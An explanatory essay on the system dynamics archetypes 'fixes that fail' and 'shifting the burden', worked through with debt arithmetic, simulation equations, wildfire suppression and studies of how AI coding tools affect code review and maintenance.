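# Fixes That Fail and Shifting the Burden: Two System Archetypes and Their Application to AI

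## Feedback loops and the recurring structures called archetypes

"Fixes that fail" and "shifting the burden" are two patterns in which a quick remedy for a problem leaves things worse in the long run. Both names come from system dynamics, the study of how feedback and accumulation shape behaviour over time, which the engineer Jay Forrester founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s. People in the field call such patterns system archetypes, meaning small arrangements of feedback loops that recur in many settings and tend to produce the same behaviour. Management teachers have used them since the 1980s to diagnose problems that keep coming back. The two patterns also bear on current arguments about artificial intelligence (AI): whether people who rely on it will keep the skills they need to take back control, and whether income payments to the public would weaken the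 pressure for deeper reform.

The archetypes rest on the idea that much of a system's behaviour comes from its own structure. In *Thinking in Systems*, Donella Meadows (2009) describes teaching this with a Slinky, a loose toy spring. She held it from above, took away the hand beneath it, and the spring bounced. Then she did the same with the box it came in, and nothing happened. Removing the hand had only released a behaviour latent in the spring. The idea is less comfortable when applied to people. Meadows argued that a company that loses market share does so at least partly because of its own policies, even if competitors are there to take its customers.

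### A loan to pay off a loan

Take a household that can spare $150 a month and has no savings. The car breaks down and the repair costs $1,000. A lender advances the money for one month at a fee of 10 per cent. When the loan falls due the household owes $1,100, has $150 in hand, and takes out a new loan for the other $950. The month after, it does the same again. (The figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

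The debt is a stock, meaning a quantity that accumulates. Flows are the rates at which a stock fills or drains, which Meadows usually illustrates with a bathtub's tap and plughole. Paying off an old loan with a new one adds the same amount to both flows, so it doesn't change the debt. Only the fee raises the debt, and only the household's own money lowers it. A stock usually changes slowly because it changes only through its flows, so the household would need time to pay off its debt even if it stopped borrowing for new things today.

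A feedback loop exists when the level of a stock affects the flows into or out of that same stock. Here the fee is a tenth of the debt, so a larger debt brings a larger fee, which makes the debt larger still. This is a reinforcing loop, which amplifies a change in the direction it started. A savings account that earns interest grows through the same kind of loop, to the saver's benefit. The repayments form a balancing loop, which works against a change and pushes a quantity towards a goal. The household sends its spare money to the lender until the debt reaches zero. The original loan belongs to another balancing loop, in which a shortage of cash led the household to borrow, and the loan ended the shortage.

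The size of the debt determines which loop dominates. If the household owes D dollars now, next month it will owe 1.1 × D − 150. At $1,500 the fee equals the $150 repayment, so the debt stays the same. Below that level the debt shrinks because the repayment is larger than the fee, while above it the debt grows even if the household makes every payment.

| Debt at the start | First month's fee | Debt after 6 months | Debt after 12 months |
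|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 | $614 | $0 |
| $1,500 | $150 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| $2,000 | $200 | $2,386 | $3,069 |

System dynamicists call this loop dominance, meaning that the strongest loop at a given time determines how the system behaves. Dominance can shift from one loop to another. Suppose the household has made three payments and reduced the debt to about $835 when the gearbox fails and costs another $1,000. The debt is now $1,835, high enough that the interest exceeds the payments. A year later the household owes about $2,550 despite having paid the lender $1,800, even though the lender's terms and the household's discipline in paying have not changed.

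Peter Senge, then a researcher in Forrester's group at MIT, described a similar contest between feedback loops in a growing company. In *Systems Principles for Leadership*, Senge (1985) simulated a firm whose orders outrun its capacity, so that customers wait longer for delivery. Two balancing loops can shorten the wait. Managers may add capacity, or customers may go elsewhere until the firm can serve those who are left. If managers are slow, the loss of customers shortens the wait instead. In the simulation, the delivery delay fell back to its goal within about a year, which removed the evidence that capacity had ever been short, but the firm had stopped growing.

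Delay matters in the loan as well. The relief comes on the day of the loan and the fee a month later, and it is hard to tell from the first fee how much the debt will grow. A household with nothing to spare, rolling over the full amount each time, would owe $1,100 after one month and $3,138 after twelve. Senge's simulated firm also did better before it did worse. When he had it run a sales promotion in the middle of its slump, demand rose 15 per cent over three months, but nine months after the promotion began it had fallen back to its old depressed level. These results depend on the numbers Senge put into the model, though he reported that the basic pattern survived large changes to them. He concluded that the longer the delay between the early benefit and the later harm, the more likely people are to repeat the ineffective remedy.

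### Drawing the loops

Such a structure is usually drawn as a causal loop diagram, in which arrows join the variables and a sign on each arrow shows the direction of the effect. Kim and Anderson (1998), in *Systems Archetype Basics*, write "s" where two variables move in the same direction and "o" where they move in opposite directions. Other authors use plus and minus. In the household's first loop, a bigger cash shortage leads to more borrowing (s), and more borrowing reduces the shortage (o). The second loop starts with the same arrow, but then borrowing increases debt (s), debt increases fees (s), and a month later the fees increase the cash shortage (s). A loop is balancing if it has an odd number of "o" arrows and reinforcing if it has an even number or none.

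The notation can mislead when one variable adds to another. If the monthly fee drops from $200 to $190, the debt keeps rising, only a little more slowly. Daniel Kim, who wrote a series of teaching guides to the archetypes, allows for this in *Systems Archetypes I* (1992). His key to the symbols lets an "s" arrow mean either that two variables change in the same direction or that one adds to the other. The second meaning is the right one for a flow into a stock.

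A more serious limit is that the arrows don't show quantities. All three rows of the table above have the same diagram, though in one the household is free of debt within a year and in another its debt grows by half. Finding the $1,500 line requires knowing the fee and the repayment. Kim and Anderson describe causal loop diagrams as representations of people's understanding of a system, which are useful because they let others inspect that understanding. That seems the right amount of trust to put in them, since a diagram records which loops somebody believes exist. That person may be wrong about the loops or may not have worked out which of them matters.

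### From a model of a city to a list for managers

Forrester came to social questions from engineering. *Jay Wright Forrester* (Lane and Sterman, 2011) traces system dynamics to his early work on digital computers and on servomechanisms, devices that sense and correct their own errors. His book *Urban Dynamics* (1969) applied the method to a city. In its model, replacing slums with good low-cost housing made things slightly better at first and worse later. In a 1989 speech that *McKinsey Quarterly* adapted, Forrester was still explaining why such housing had failed to renew inner-city neighbourhoods. According to Senge, the new housing did improve the lives of the urban poor, until more people moved in and needed homes.

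It is unclear how far real cities bear this out. Lane and Smart (1994), in *Mad, Bad and Dangerous To Know*, a history of the field's reusable models, point out that Forrester had distilled his earlier general models from actual cases. The urban model, by contrast, was a hypothesis that he built from argued assumptions and offered for others to evaluate, which is hard because of the scale of a city. He still drew broad lessons. In an essay that *Reason* reprinted as *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, he warned that social programmes tend to address symptoms instead of causes, and that a policy change can have a long-run effect opposite to its initial one.

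Few people could build or run models like these. In the summer of 1982 Meadows published an essay in the magazine *CoEvolution Quarterly*, "Whole Earth Models and Systems", which put several of Forrester's lessons and some of her own into small causal loop diagrams. One showed an intervenor, an outside party that takes over a task a system used to do for itself. She called the results "computer-free systems insights that any adult can carry in his or her head". She wrote that many social policies solve their problems permanently, and that the new way of looking was for problems that resist solution in many cultures and over long periods (passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Donella Meadows*). According to Lane and Smart, about half the archetypes in the book that later made them famous take their form from this essay, and all of them take their style from it.

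Senge's *The Fifth Discipline* (1990) brought the archetypes to a wide management audience. Several people had already worked on them, though the teaching guides differ on who. Kim and Anderson's 1998 workbook says that Michael Goodman, Charles Kiefer, Jennifer Kemeny and Senge described, diagrammed and catalogued the recurring structures in the 1980s as "systems templates", drawing partly on notes by John Sterman. Kim's earlier guide credits Senge, Goodman and Kemeny, of the firm Innovation Associates, together with Sterman, Ernst Diehl and Christian Kampmann of the System Dynamics Group at MIT. It leaves out Kiefer, and its acknowledgements do not mention Meadows, whom the 1998 workbook does mention. Kim also says Senge coined the term "archetype" in the 1990 book, but Lane and Smart found that he had written of "archetypal structures" in a conference paper five years earlier.

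Nobody has settled how many archetypes there are. In 1980 Forrester guessed that about twenty basic structures would cover 90 per cent of the policy issues most managers meet, a figure that Lane and Smart say nobody could ever prove. In 1985 Senge expected a useful library to contain well under fifty. The Systems Thinker's *"Positive" Systems Archetypes* lists eight original archetypes and two later additions, while the system dynamicist Eric Wolstenholme has since reduced them to four. Because the number changes so easily, the list looks more like a way to organise teaching than a finding about the world. Kim called the archetypes the systems thinker's "paint-by-numbers" set, a starting point for building a clearer account of a particular case.

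Lane and Smart had a sharper worry, that Senge had not fully justified presenting his archetypal structures as the building blocks of all systems. They also noticed that the archetypes encourage people to infer a familiar set of loops directly from a familiar pattern of behaviour. Most system dynamicists treat such a pattern only as a hint about the structure behind it, since different structures can produce similar curves. For example, a household's debt may keep rising because of its lender's fees or because the household has lost part of its wages, and a graph of the debt alone would not distinguish the two.

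The eight archetypes that Kim and Anderson teach, following Senge, are fixes that fail, shifting the burden, escalation, tragedy of the commons, drifting goals, success to the successful, limits to success, and growth and underinvestment. Kim and Anderson call shifting the burden a "close cousin" of fixes that fail, and The Systems Thinker's *Systems Archetypes III* (2016) files both under "balancing corrections". Both begin when somebody faces a problem symptom, the visible trouble that people act on, and applies a remedy that works at first. This early success makes both patterns hard to recognise from the inside. If someone borrows money to repair a car and the car runs again, they have good reason to think that borrowing works.

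Kim and Anderson open their chapter on fixes that fail with a borrower like this, an entrepreneur who covers his cash shortages first from savings, then from a credit card and then from a loan against his house. Their next example is a national government that borrows to pay for its programmes and then borrows again, partly to meet the payments on its earlier debt. The sums and institutions differ enormously, but the feedback loops are the same, and the word "archetype" refers to this shared structure. The loops may not be equally strong in both cases, because the government, unlike the entrepreneur, can raise taxes.

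In fixes that fail, the remedy has a delayed side effect that worsens the original symptom, as when the lender's fee adds to the household's next cash shortage. Shifting the burden also involves a slower remedy that acts on the cause, called the fundamental solution. For the household, this might be a better-paid job. The quick remedy may not worsen the symptom later, but it relieves it so well that people feel less pressure to pursue the fundamental solution or lose the capacity to do so.

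## Fixes that fail and the side effects that bring the problem back

When the household borrowed to repair its car, the loan was the fix and the fee was the side effect that contributed to another shortage a month later. Borrowing is part of both the balancing and reinforcing loops, so a larger loan relieves the current shortage more but also makes the next one worse.

The delay also hides the cause. *Systems Archetypes II* (Kim, 1994) describes short-lived fixes after which the symptoms return looking like new problems. People who see them as new have no reason to blame the earlier fix, so they use more of it.

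### When the side effect outruns the fix

Two equations are enough to show when this ends badly. Let P be the size of the problem and U the size of the side effect that has built up. In each period people fix a share k of the problem. Each unit they fix creates a units of side effect, and each unit of side effect adds e units to the problem per period. A share d of the side effect fades by itself. Then:

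dP/dt = eU − kP

dU/dt = akP − dU

Suppose people remove one unit of the problem. This creates *a* units of side effect, each of which lasts 1/*d* periods on average and adds *e* units to the problem per period. Removing one unit therefore eventually adds *ea*/*d* new units. If *ea*/*d* is below one, each round is smaller than the last and the problem dies out. If it is above one, the problem grows without limit.

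The same result follows from the algebra. If P and U both grow at a rate r, then r² + (k + d)r + k(d − ea) = 0. When ea exceeds d, the last term is negative, so one solution for r is positive and the growing part eventually dominates. When ea is below d, both solutions are negative. The fix strength k multiplies the last term but can't change its sign, so a stronger fix affects how fast the problem changes but not whether it eventually grows.

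For example, with a = 0.5, e = 0.3 and d = 0.1, each unit of the problem removed brings back 1.5 units. If people fix a quarter of the problem per period, it falls at first but later doubles about every 21 periods. With a fix four times as strong, the problem falls further at first but then doubles every 16 periods. If people did nothing, the problem would stay the same size. If e were 0.1 instead, each unit removed would bring back only half a unit, so either fix would end the problem.

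### A simulated fix that can fail or succeed

Dowling, MacDonald and Richardson (1995), in *Simulation of Systems Archetypes*, turned Senge's diagram of this archetype into a working model. The problem starts at 100, with k = 0.25, a = 0.88 and d = 0.1. (Their text gives k as 10 per cent, but the printed code uses 0.25.) Unlike the two equations, the model averages the fix over roughly one period before the fix feeds the side effect, and it replaces the constant e with a table. A side effect of up to 20 adds nothing to the problem. At 30 it adds 1 unit per period, at 40 it adds 6.5, and at 100 it adds 49.

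In their simulation, the problem shrank at first, then grew past its starting level. They concluded that even a stronger fix fails in the long run. A second model, which treats the fix as a stock, behaved similarly, and they could not decide which model better represented the diagram.

As long as the side effect stays below 20, as it does at the start of the table, it doesn't feed back into the problem, which shrinks by a quarter per period. Under the printed equations, the side effect then peaks after about six periods at 0.59 of the starting problem (0.48 without the averaging). The fix therefore permanently cures a starting problem below about 33, because the side effect never passes 20. This bound is conservative, since problems of up to about 57 also die out because the little harm they cause fades faster than it builds.

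Of the three cases in this table, Dowling and colleagues ran only the one in the top row. The figures for all three come from working through their printed equations.

| Starting problem | Fix strength k | Highest side effect | What happens to the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | Keeps rising | Falls to about 55, is back at 100 after about 10 periods |
| 30 | 0.25 | About 18 | Disappears |
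| 100 | 0.05 | About 23 | Disappears slowly, with about 30 left after 25 periods |

The bottom row is surprising because a weaker fix cures a problem that the original fix makes worse. The weaker fix works slowly enough for the side effect to fade along the way. Fix strength dropped out of the simple equations only because they made harm proportional to the side effect at every level. When some levels of the side effect are harmless, the pace of the fix matters. However, people may not tolerate a problem that takes 14 periods to halve.

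Growth without limit also comes from the simple equations. The harm table ends at 49 units per period, and if harm stays at that ceiling, the problem levels off near 196. *The Senge Archetypes* (Haslett, 2017) likewise describes computer versions of the archetypes that settle into a new equilibrium.

### Putting out wildfires

Wildfire suppression is a common example of this archetype, and at first it works very well. *Fighting every wildfire ensures the big fires are more extreme* (Kreider, 2024) reports that US crews stop about 98 per cent of wildfires before they have burned 100 acres. Another version of the article, Civil Beat's *Most wildfires are put out quickly but that's causing more severe fires* (2024), adds that the 2 per cent that escape account for about 98 per cent of the area burned in a typical year. Brush and dead wood that a fire would have consumed stay on the ground as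 fuel (U in the equations) and make later fires harder to put out. Fire researchers call this the suppression paradox.

The effect is hard to measure in real forests because people have suppressed fires in almost every landscape. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, therefore simulated thousands of fires under identical conditions, changing only how hard crews fought them. The simulations covered increases in fuel and dryness that would take 240 years at the assumed rates. As fuel built up, the area burned each year doubled every 19 years under maximum suppression and every 94 years without any. Maximum suppression also increased average fire severity by about as much as 102 years of fuel build-up would.

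Most of that extra severity, however, comes from what Kreider and colleagues call the suppression bias, not from the delayed loop. Crews easily put out mild fires and often fail against extreme ones, so the fires that remain are the severe ones. This effect is immediate and needs no extra fuel. The simulation was designed to isolate it, and Kreider and colleagues set the amount of fuel themselves instead of letting each extinguished fire add to it. The simulation therefore supports one link of the archetype, from more fuel to more burning, but it doesn't measure how much fuel a suppressed fire adds and so can't establish whether ea exceeds d.

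Whether suppression counts as a failed fix also depends on which symptom is measured. Kreider and colleagues found that suppression still reduced the total area burned compared with leaving every fire alone. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, a 2013 simulation of Mediterranean landscapes, also found that strong active suppression cut the burned area by up to about 89 per cent, with little difference between climate scenarios. Someone who counts hectares burned could reasonably say that the fix holds, but that is harder to say if the measure is severely burned forest.

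The last arrow, from the returning problem to more of the fix, works partly through public opinion. Kreider and colleagues suggest that people who experience only extreme fires see less value in mild ones, and so are less willing to let any burn. They also simulated the opposite policy of fighting intense fires harder than mild ones. The share of each fire that burned at high severity fell by about 15 per cent relative to no suppression, and with growing fuel the burned area took 133 years to double. In a real forest, such a policy would also let mild fires clear some of the fuel, which would appear in the equations as a lower *a* or a higher *d*. Philip Higuera, a co-author of the study, said in the University of Montana's *New UM Study Reveals Unintended Consequences of Fire Suppression* (2024) that accepting more fires, where that is safe, matters as much as reducing fuel.

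### Code written by AI

Software teams usually have a backlog of features and repairs they haven't had time to write. AI tools shrink the backlog by writing code quickly, but someone still has to review that code and maintain it for as long as it stays in use. If this work takes up enough of the team's time, the backlog returns.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to following the whole loop. It compares 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30 per cent and code complexity by 42 per cent, and both stayed up. The more complex code slowed later work, as the archetype predicts.

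But the loop was too weak to explain the whole relapse. According to estimates by He and colleagues, complexity would have had to increase about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel the gain in speed. They think many developers grew frustrated with the tool and stopped using it. The adoptions date from 2024 and early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

The evidence on review is more consistent. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) found that experienced developers on Microsoft's open-source projects reviewed 6.5 per cent more code and committed 19 per cent less of their own after GitHub released an early version of its Copilot assistant in 2021. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large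 software company last summer. Since AI-assisted coding arrived, 56 per cent had found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22 per cent had found it easier. Many also said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, which lets through more faults that have to be repaired later. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 61 per cent of respondents saw low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a problem, though only 26 per cent called them a major one.

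An obvious response is to have AI do the reviewing too, which would apply more of the same fix. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, as they began to use GitHub's AI reviewer. The maintainers then handled about 10 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes), with 14 per cent more comments on each. Requests from human accounts went through slightly faster, and those from bot accounts more slowly. Most of these bots follow fixed rules, so the result is weak evidence about AI agents. Maintainers may also switch the reviewer on when they expect a busy period, which would produce some of the same pattern.

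Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for reviewing had no less trouble keeping up than those who didn't, yet 78 per cent of respondents thought that AI had made their reviews better and 68 per cent that it had made them faster. Perhaps the most overloaded developers are the most likely to turn to AI for help. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes a more drastic fix, which is to replace human review entirely with checks by AI agents. That would empty the review queue, but any faults the agents missed would still come back as maintenance.

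Researchers disagree most about whether AI-written code is harder to maintain. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, most of them professionals. Some added a feature to a web application with or without AI, and others then extended the result by hand. The second group worked about as fast and as well on code written with AI as on code written without it. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026), AI agents did the extending. They usually solved fewer tasks when building on agent code than on human code, by up to 13.1 percentage points, though in 4 of 16 comparisons they did as well or better. Both results can be true, since Borg and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and people may be able to work around oddities in code that cause an agent to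 fail.

Other studies follow code after it enters a project. *Will It Survive?* (2026) reports that developers did not modify agent code sooner than human code in the same projects. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) ran 88 versions of the analysis to test how much such results depend on method. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly Copilot, tended to stay unmodified for longer than human code. Code from Devin, an agent that works on its own, was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 versions when every line was treated as independent, but in only 3 when the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

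Code that people rarely change isn't necessarily good. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) also found fewer changes to AI-written files, but noted that people may rarely use those files or may struggle to understand them. Humans did about 83 per cent of the maintenance.

The findings on security don't contradict each other, because they make different comparisons. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that agent code was less likely than human code to contain a security weakness. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, found that AI-authored changes introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. Their study had no human code for comparison, so human programmers might have done worse. They also traced the flaws of every kind that AI had introduced and found that most of this side effect fades,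 though 22.7 per cent of the flaws were still in the latest version of the code.

Nearly all of these comparisons are between equal amounts of code, but the load on a team also depends on how much code there is. If AI-written code is as easy to maintain as human code and a team produces three times as much of it, the team has about three times as much new code to maintain. This is probably why reviewers report such strain while the line-by-line studies find so few problems.

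Teams have some control over the side effect. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compares projects by how developed their AI practices are, such as keeping written instructions for the tools alongside the code. After adopting agents, projects with the least developed practices saw quality decline with little sign of recovery. In the other projects, quality dipped and then steadied. They gained about as much speed as the first group, so they seem to have reduced the side effect without giving up any of the fix. The projects that relied on agents most heavily were a partial exception, because the share of duplicated lines in their code rose by 31 per cent, although the code grew no more complex.

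## Shifting the burden and the displacement of lasting solutions

Suppose the household could borrow without paying a fee. A loan would then not deepen the next shortage, so the loop that makes a fix fail would be gone. But the household could still fall into the pattern called shifting the burden, staying short of money for years because borrowing whenever the cash runs out makes it easy to put off looking for a better-paid job.

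### Two solutions that respond to one symptom

Two balancing loops start from the cash shortage. In the fast one, the person takes out the loan, a symptomatic solution that quickly reduces the symptom but leaves its cause in place. The slow one involves the fundamental solution, a better job. The person looks for one because of the shortage, and some months later a higher wage ends it.

A third loop runs through a side effect of borrowing. The household might repay its loans with money it was saving for a training course. More borrowing means more repayments (s), and more repayments make a better job less likely (o). A better job would reduce the shortage (o), and a shortage leads to more borrowing (s). Because the loop has two "o" arrows, it is reinforcing, so each round of borrowing makes another more likely.

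The usual diagram leaves out the problem itself, which the modeller Karim Chichakly adds in isee systems' *Shifting the Burden* (2010). The household's problem is that it spends more than it earns, and the shortage is a symptom. A better job shrinks the problem and therefore the shortage. A loan covers only the shortage, so the household runs short again next month.

### Loss of pressure and loss of capacity

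Relief can harm the fundamental solution in two ways. With loss of pressure, people put less effort into the solution because the symptom no longer hurts. With loss of capacity, the skill, institution or resource that the solution needs decays. A household that stops looking for work because the loan has paid the rent has lost pressure, and one that has spent the money it saved for a course has lost capacity. If the lender stops lending, both households feel the shortage at once, but only the one that kept its savings can resume where it stopped.

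The teaching literature describes both a loss of pressure to pursue the fundamental solution and a loss of the ability to do so, but does not always distinguish them. Senge's 1990 definition, which Bourguet-Díaz and Pérez-Salazar quote in *On Mathematical Structures for Systems Archetypes*, puts them in sequence. People use the fundamental measures less and less, and over time the capabilities behind those measures may atrophy. The Systems Thinker's *Shifting the Burden Revisited* describes relief that diverts attention from the fundamental solution and a side effect that reduces the ability to invest in it. But in Kim's *System Archetypes at a Glance*, the side effect also diverts attention, which is closer to a loss of pressure.

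Loss of pressure can occur without any side effect, because both balancing loops respond to the same symptom and the faster one removes the signal that drives the slower one. The Systems Thinker's *Shifting the Burden* gives the example of a refrigerator manufacturer with too few engineers for a new design. Its managers hire an outside firm to do the work and also start recruiting. The firm does the job well, other matters become more urgent, and the recruiting stops until the next shortage. The company is still as able to recruit as before. If this goes on for long enough, however, its in-house engineering capability shrinks, and the loss of pressure leads to a loss of capacity.

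Capacity can also decay while the pressure is rising. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. Managers who miss a production target can have people work harder, which helps today, or have them improve the process, which helps later. Overworked staff free up time by skipping maintenance and improvement. Output rises at first because skipped maintenance doesn't cause breakdowns right away. Later the process deteriorates, output falls short again, and managers push harder still. Everyone in such a plant feels the problem. A manager at an electronics plant told Repenning and Sterman that supervisors spent all their time keeping the line going.

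Landry and Sterman, in *The Capability Trap*, see the same pattern in the Washington, DC, metro. A former general manager recalled that two-thirds of the staff due at a safety training session would miss it because their managers needed them for something more important. In 2015 federal inspectors found that the metro had missed or fallen behind on scheduled maintenance. Landry and Sterman offer the case as a first assessment, not proof, and a transit system can decay for other reasons, such as a lack of money. They also point out that extra hours of production necessarily take time from improvement, whereas the hours that improvement saves go back into improvement only if managers choose to put them there.

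The lost capacity can also be financial. Chichakly simulated a person who takes home $2,000 a month, spends $3,000, and turns to credit cards once the savings are gone. After 30 months the debt exceeds $35,000 and the interest is almost $600 a month. Balancing the budget, the fundamental solution, would have required cutting $1,000 a month at the start but now requires cutting nearly $1,600.

### The 1995 simulation

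Dowling and colleagues built both mechanisms into a working model. It has three stocks, which are the symptom P, the strength of the fundamental solution F, and the accumulated side effect S. P starts at 100 and the others at zero. Their printed equations amount to:

dP/dt = P × (0.2 − m(F) − q(P) − 0.1)

dF/dt = g(P) − F × S

dS/dt = 0.05 × q(P)

Left alone, the symptom gains 20 per cent and loses 10 per cent each period. The symptomatic solution removes a further share, q(P), which is 27 per cent when the symptom is at 100 and falls as the symptom shrinks. The fundamental solution removes the share m(F), which is almost zero until F passes 0.2 and reaches its maximum of 20 per cent when F is 1.

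Pressure affects the fundamental solution, F, through g(P), the effort that people put into it. F gains 0.05 per period when the symptom is at 100, 0.133 when it is at 200, and nothing when there is no symptom. The model responds to the symptom with a lag of about one period. Capacity affects F through the term F × S, which reduces F in proportion to the side effect that the symptomatic solution has left behind.

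Dowling and colleagues ran the model with and without the symptomatic solution. With it, the symptom fell by about 40 per cent and levelled off, while the fundamental solution grew at first and then dwindled. Without it, the symptom became much worse before declining towards zero.

The printed equations don't quite give the first result. The symptom stops changing when the two solutions together remove 10 per cent of it per period. Once the fundamental solution has withered, the symptomatic one does this alone when the symptom is near 27, whereas the paper reports about 60. The difference arises because the equations make a tenth of the symptom fade by itself each period, which the text of the paper never mentions. Without this fading, the symptom would settle near 66, close to the reported figure. But then the equations would not reproduce the other run, because even a full-strength fundamental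 solution would only match the symptom's growth and could never reduce it. Either way, the symptomatic solution leaves a permanent symptom, so the discrepancy affects the size of the result but not its direction.

### What defeats the fundamental solution

Changing one part of the model at a time separates the effects of pressure and capacity. The first two rows of this table correspond to the runs that Dowling and colleagues reported, and the others change one or two assumptions. All the figures are calculated from the printed equations. The fundamental solution can hold the symptom down on its own once F reaches about 0.61.

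| Symptomatic solution | Change to the equations | Fundamental solution (F) | Symptom (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | None | Peaks near 0.23, then withers | Settles near 27 |
| Off | None | Passes 0.61 after about 8 periods | Rises to about 185, then approaches zero |
| On | Side effect does no damage | Passes 0.61 after about 34 periods | Falls to about 4 after 60 periods and keeps falling |
| On | Side effect does no damage, but F loses 5% per period by itself | Stays near 0.25 | Settles near 25 |
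| Off | F loses 5% per period by itself | Settles near 0.61 | Settles near 61 after large swings |

In the first row, the fundamental solution peaks after about ten periods, when it removes roughly half a per cent of the symptom per period, compared with about 15 per cent for the symptomatic solution. It then declines because of the side effect. The side effect cannot fade under these equations, so it grows for as long as anyone uses the symptomatic solution and destroys a growing share of F each period. Changing the 0.05 in the last equation to a smaller number would only postpone the decline. Dowling and colleagues therefore assumed the fundamental solution's failure when they wrote the equations.

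Chichakly likewise argues that the side effect must be a stock because it persists, but a stock can also drain. If the side effect faded by 10 per cent per period, F would hold at about 0.28 and the symptom would settle near 24, hardly better than before. If it faded by more than about a fifth per period, the fundamental solution would eventually become strong enough to eliminate the symptom. The outcome here depends more on whether and how fast the damage from a quick remedy heals than on whether there is any damage.

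With the damage removed, as in the third row, the only harm is loss of pressure. The symptomatic solution keeps the symptom low, so people put little effort into the fundamental one, and F takes about 34 periods to reach the strength it would otherwise reach in 8. F still reaches it because nothing wears away what people have already built. Until about period 38, the symptom is also lower than it would have been without the symptomatic solution. On these assumptions, most people would sensibly choose the symptomatic solution, since they would suffer much less during the longer wait for a lasting cure.

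Even with the damage included, the choice is closer than the archetype's reputation suggests. Without the symptomatic solution, the symptom nearly doubles before it improves. With it, the cumulative symptom stays lower for roughly the first hundred periods. The exact number means little, since Dowling and colleagues did not fit the model to any real case. But someone who picks the quick remedy may be making a reasonable trade, particularly if they expect to leave before period 100.

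Loss of pressure becomes more dangerous when the fundamental solution decays by itself. Repenning and Sterman describe capability as a stock that decays this way, because machines wear, procedures go out of date and no improvement lasts forever. In the fourth row, F loses 5 per cent of its strength per period, with no side effect involved. The weak effort prompted by a small symptom can then support an F of only about 0.25, far below the 0.61 needed, so the delay never ends.

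The last row fits the archetype less well. If the fundamental solution decays by itself and people work on it only when the symptom hurts them, going without the quick remedy doesn't end the problem either, because the symptom has to stay near 61 to keep them working. They end up with a much stronger fundamental solution than in the fourth row, but the symptom is more than twice as high.

*The Systems Thinker*'s article on the refrigerator manufacturer explains this. Effort on the fundamental solution is a reaction to the symptom, so it rises when the problem is acute and drops when the problem seems to be under control. The manufacturer could instead decide what engineering capability it wants and keep building it whether or not it is short of staff that year. In the equations, steady effort overcomes loss of pressure. If people kept adding 0.05 to F every period, however small the symptom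 was, F would approach 1 despite the 5 per cent decay, and the symptom would vanish with the symptomatic solution still in use. The same effort would not be enough in the first row, where the side effect keeps accumulating and eventually destroys F faster than people can build it.

### Other models of the same diagram

Translating the diagram into different equations gives a worse outcome. In the model by Bourguet-Díaz and Pérez-Salazar, the symptom starts at 20, the symptomatic solution removes 10 per cent of it per period, and the fundamental solution removes 5 per cent minus whatever the side effect has taken away. By their equations, the symptom falls to about 9 after 13 periods and then grows without limit.

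This collapse depends on a questionable step. After about three periods the side effect exceeds 5 per cent, and the share of the symptom that the fundamental solution removes becomes negative, so the solution adds to the symptom. A skill that has atrophied is useless, but it doesn't usually make things worse. If the fundamental solution could fall no lower than zero, the symptomatic solution would clear the symptom by itself, because this model has no source of new trouble. The same diagram can therefore lead to a stable, lingering symptom or to runaway growth, depending on modelling choices that it doesn't show.

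Chichakly doubts that anyone should model the whole archetype at once. He thinks the two arrows leaving the symptom usually represent a choice between two paths. His first credit-card model therefore leaves out the fundamental solution, and in his second the person borrows only while spending comes down. The refrigerator manufacturer, though, took both paths at first, and stopped recruiting because the outside firm succeeded. A model that fixes the decision in advance can't show that change.

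Bagodi and Mahanty (2015), in *Shifting the burden archetype*, offer a little evidence on how people behave inside such a structure. They built a simulation game in which players run a company in the Indian two-wheeler industry and see the results of their decisions after each planning period. Players who relied on short-term measures always failed, and those who pursued fundamental solutions succeeded. Because the game was designed to demonstrate the archetype, the failures are weak evidence of how often real companies fall into the same pattern, but they suggest that people can miss the fundamental solution even when it is available.

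### When an outsider takes over

The symptomatic solution is often help from another person or institution. Landry and Sterman trace the idea of "shifting the burden to the intervener" to Forrester's *Urban Dynamics* and his 1971 essay on social systems. Meadows treated the structure more fully and also called it "addiction" and "dependence". In her account, a system keeps something in order, but poorly or only passably. A capable, well-meaning intervener notices and takes on part of the work. Things quickly improve, but the cause of the trouble remains, so the trouble returns and the intervener does more. If the system's own ability to cope decays in the meantime, through damage or neglect, it needs still more help to stay where it is.

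The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* describes this pattern at a branch office of an insurance company. When the branch receives a claim too complex for its staff, head office sends a team of experts. The arrangement makes sense because such claims are rare and the company can't afford experts in every branch. But adjusters who want difficult work now have to move to head office or to another employer. The best ones gradually leave, and the branch struggles to find equally able replacements. More claims become too hard for the remaining staff, so the branch calls for help more often. Meanwhile, the expert team gets better with practice, which makes calling it even more attractive.

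The branch loses capacity here because skilled staff leave, not because anyone forgets how to do the work. It is also under little pressure to train people for hard claims, since it can always hand them over.

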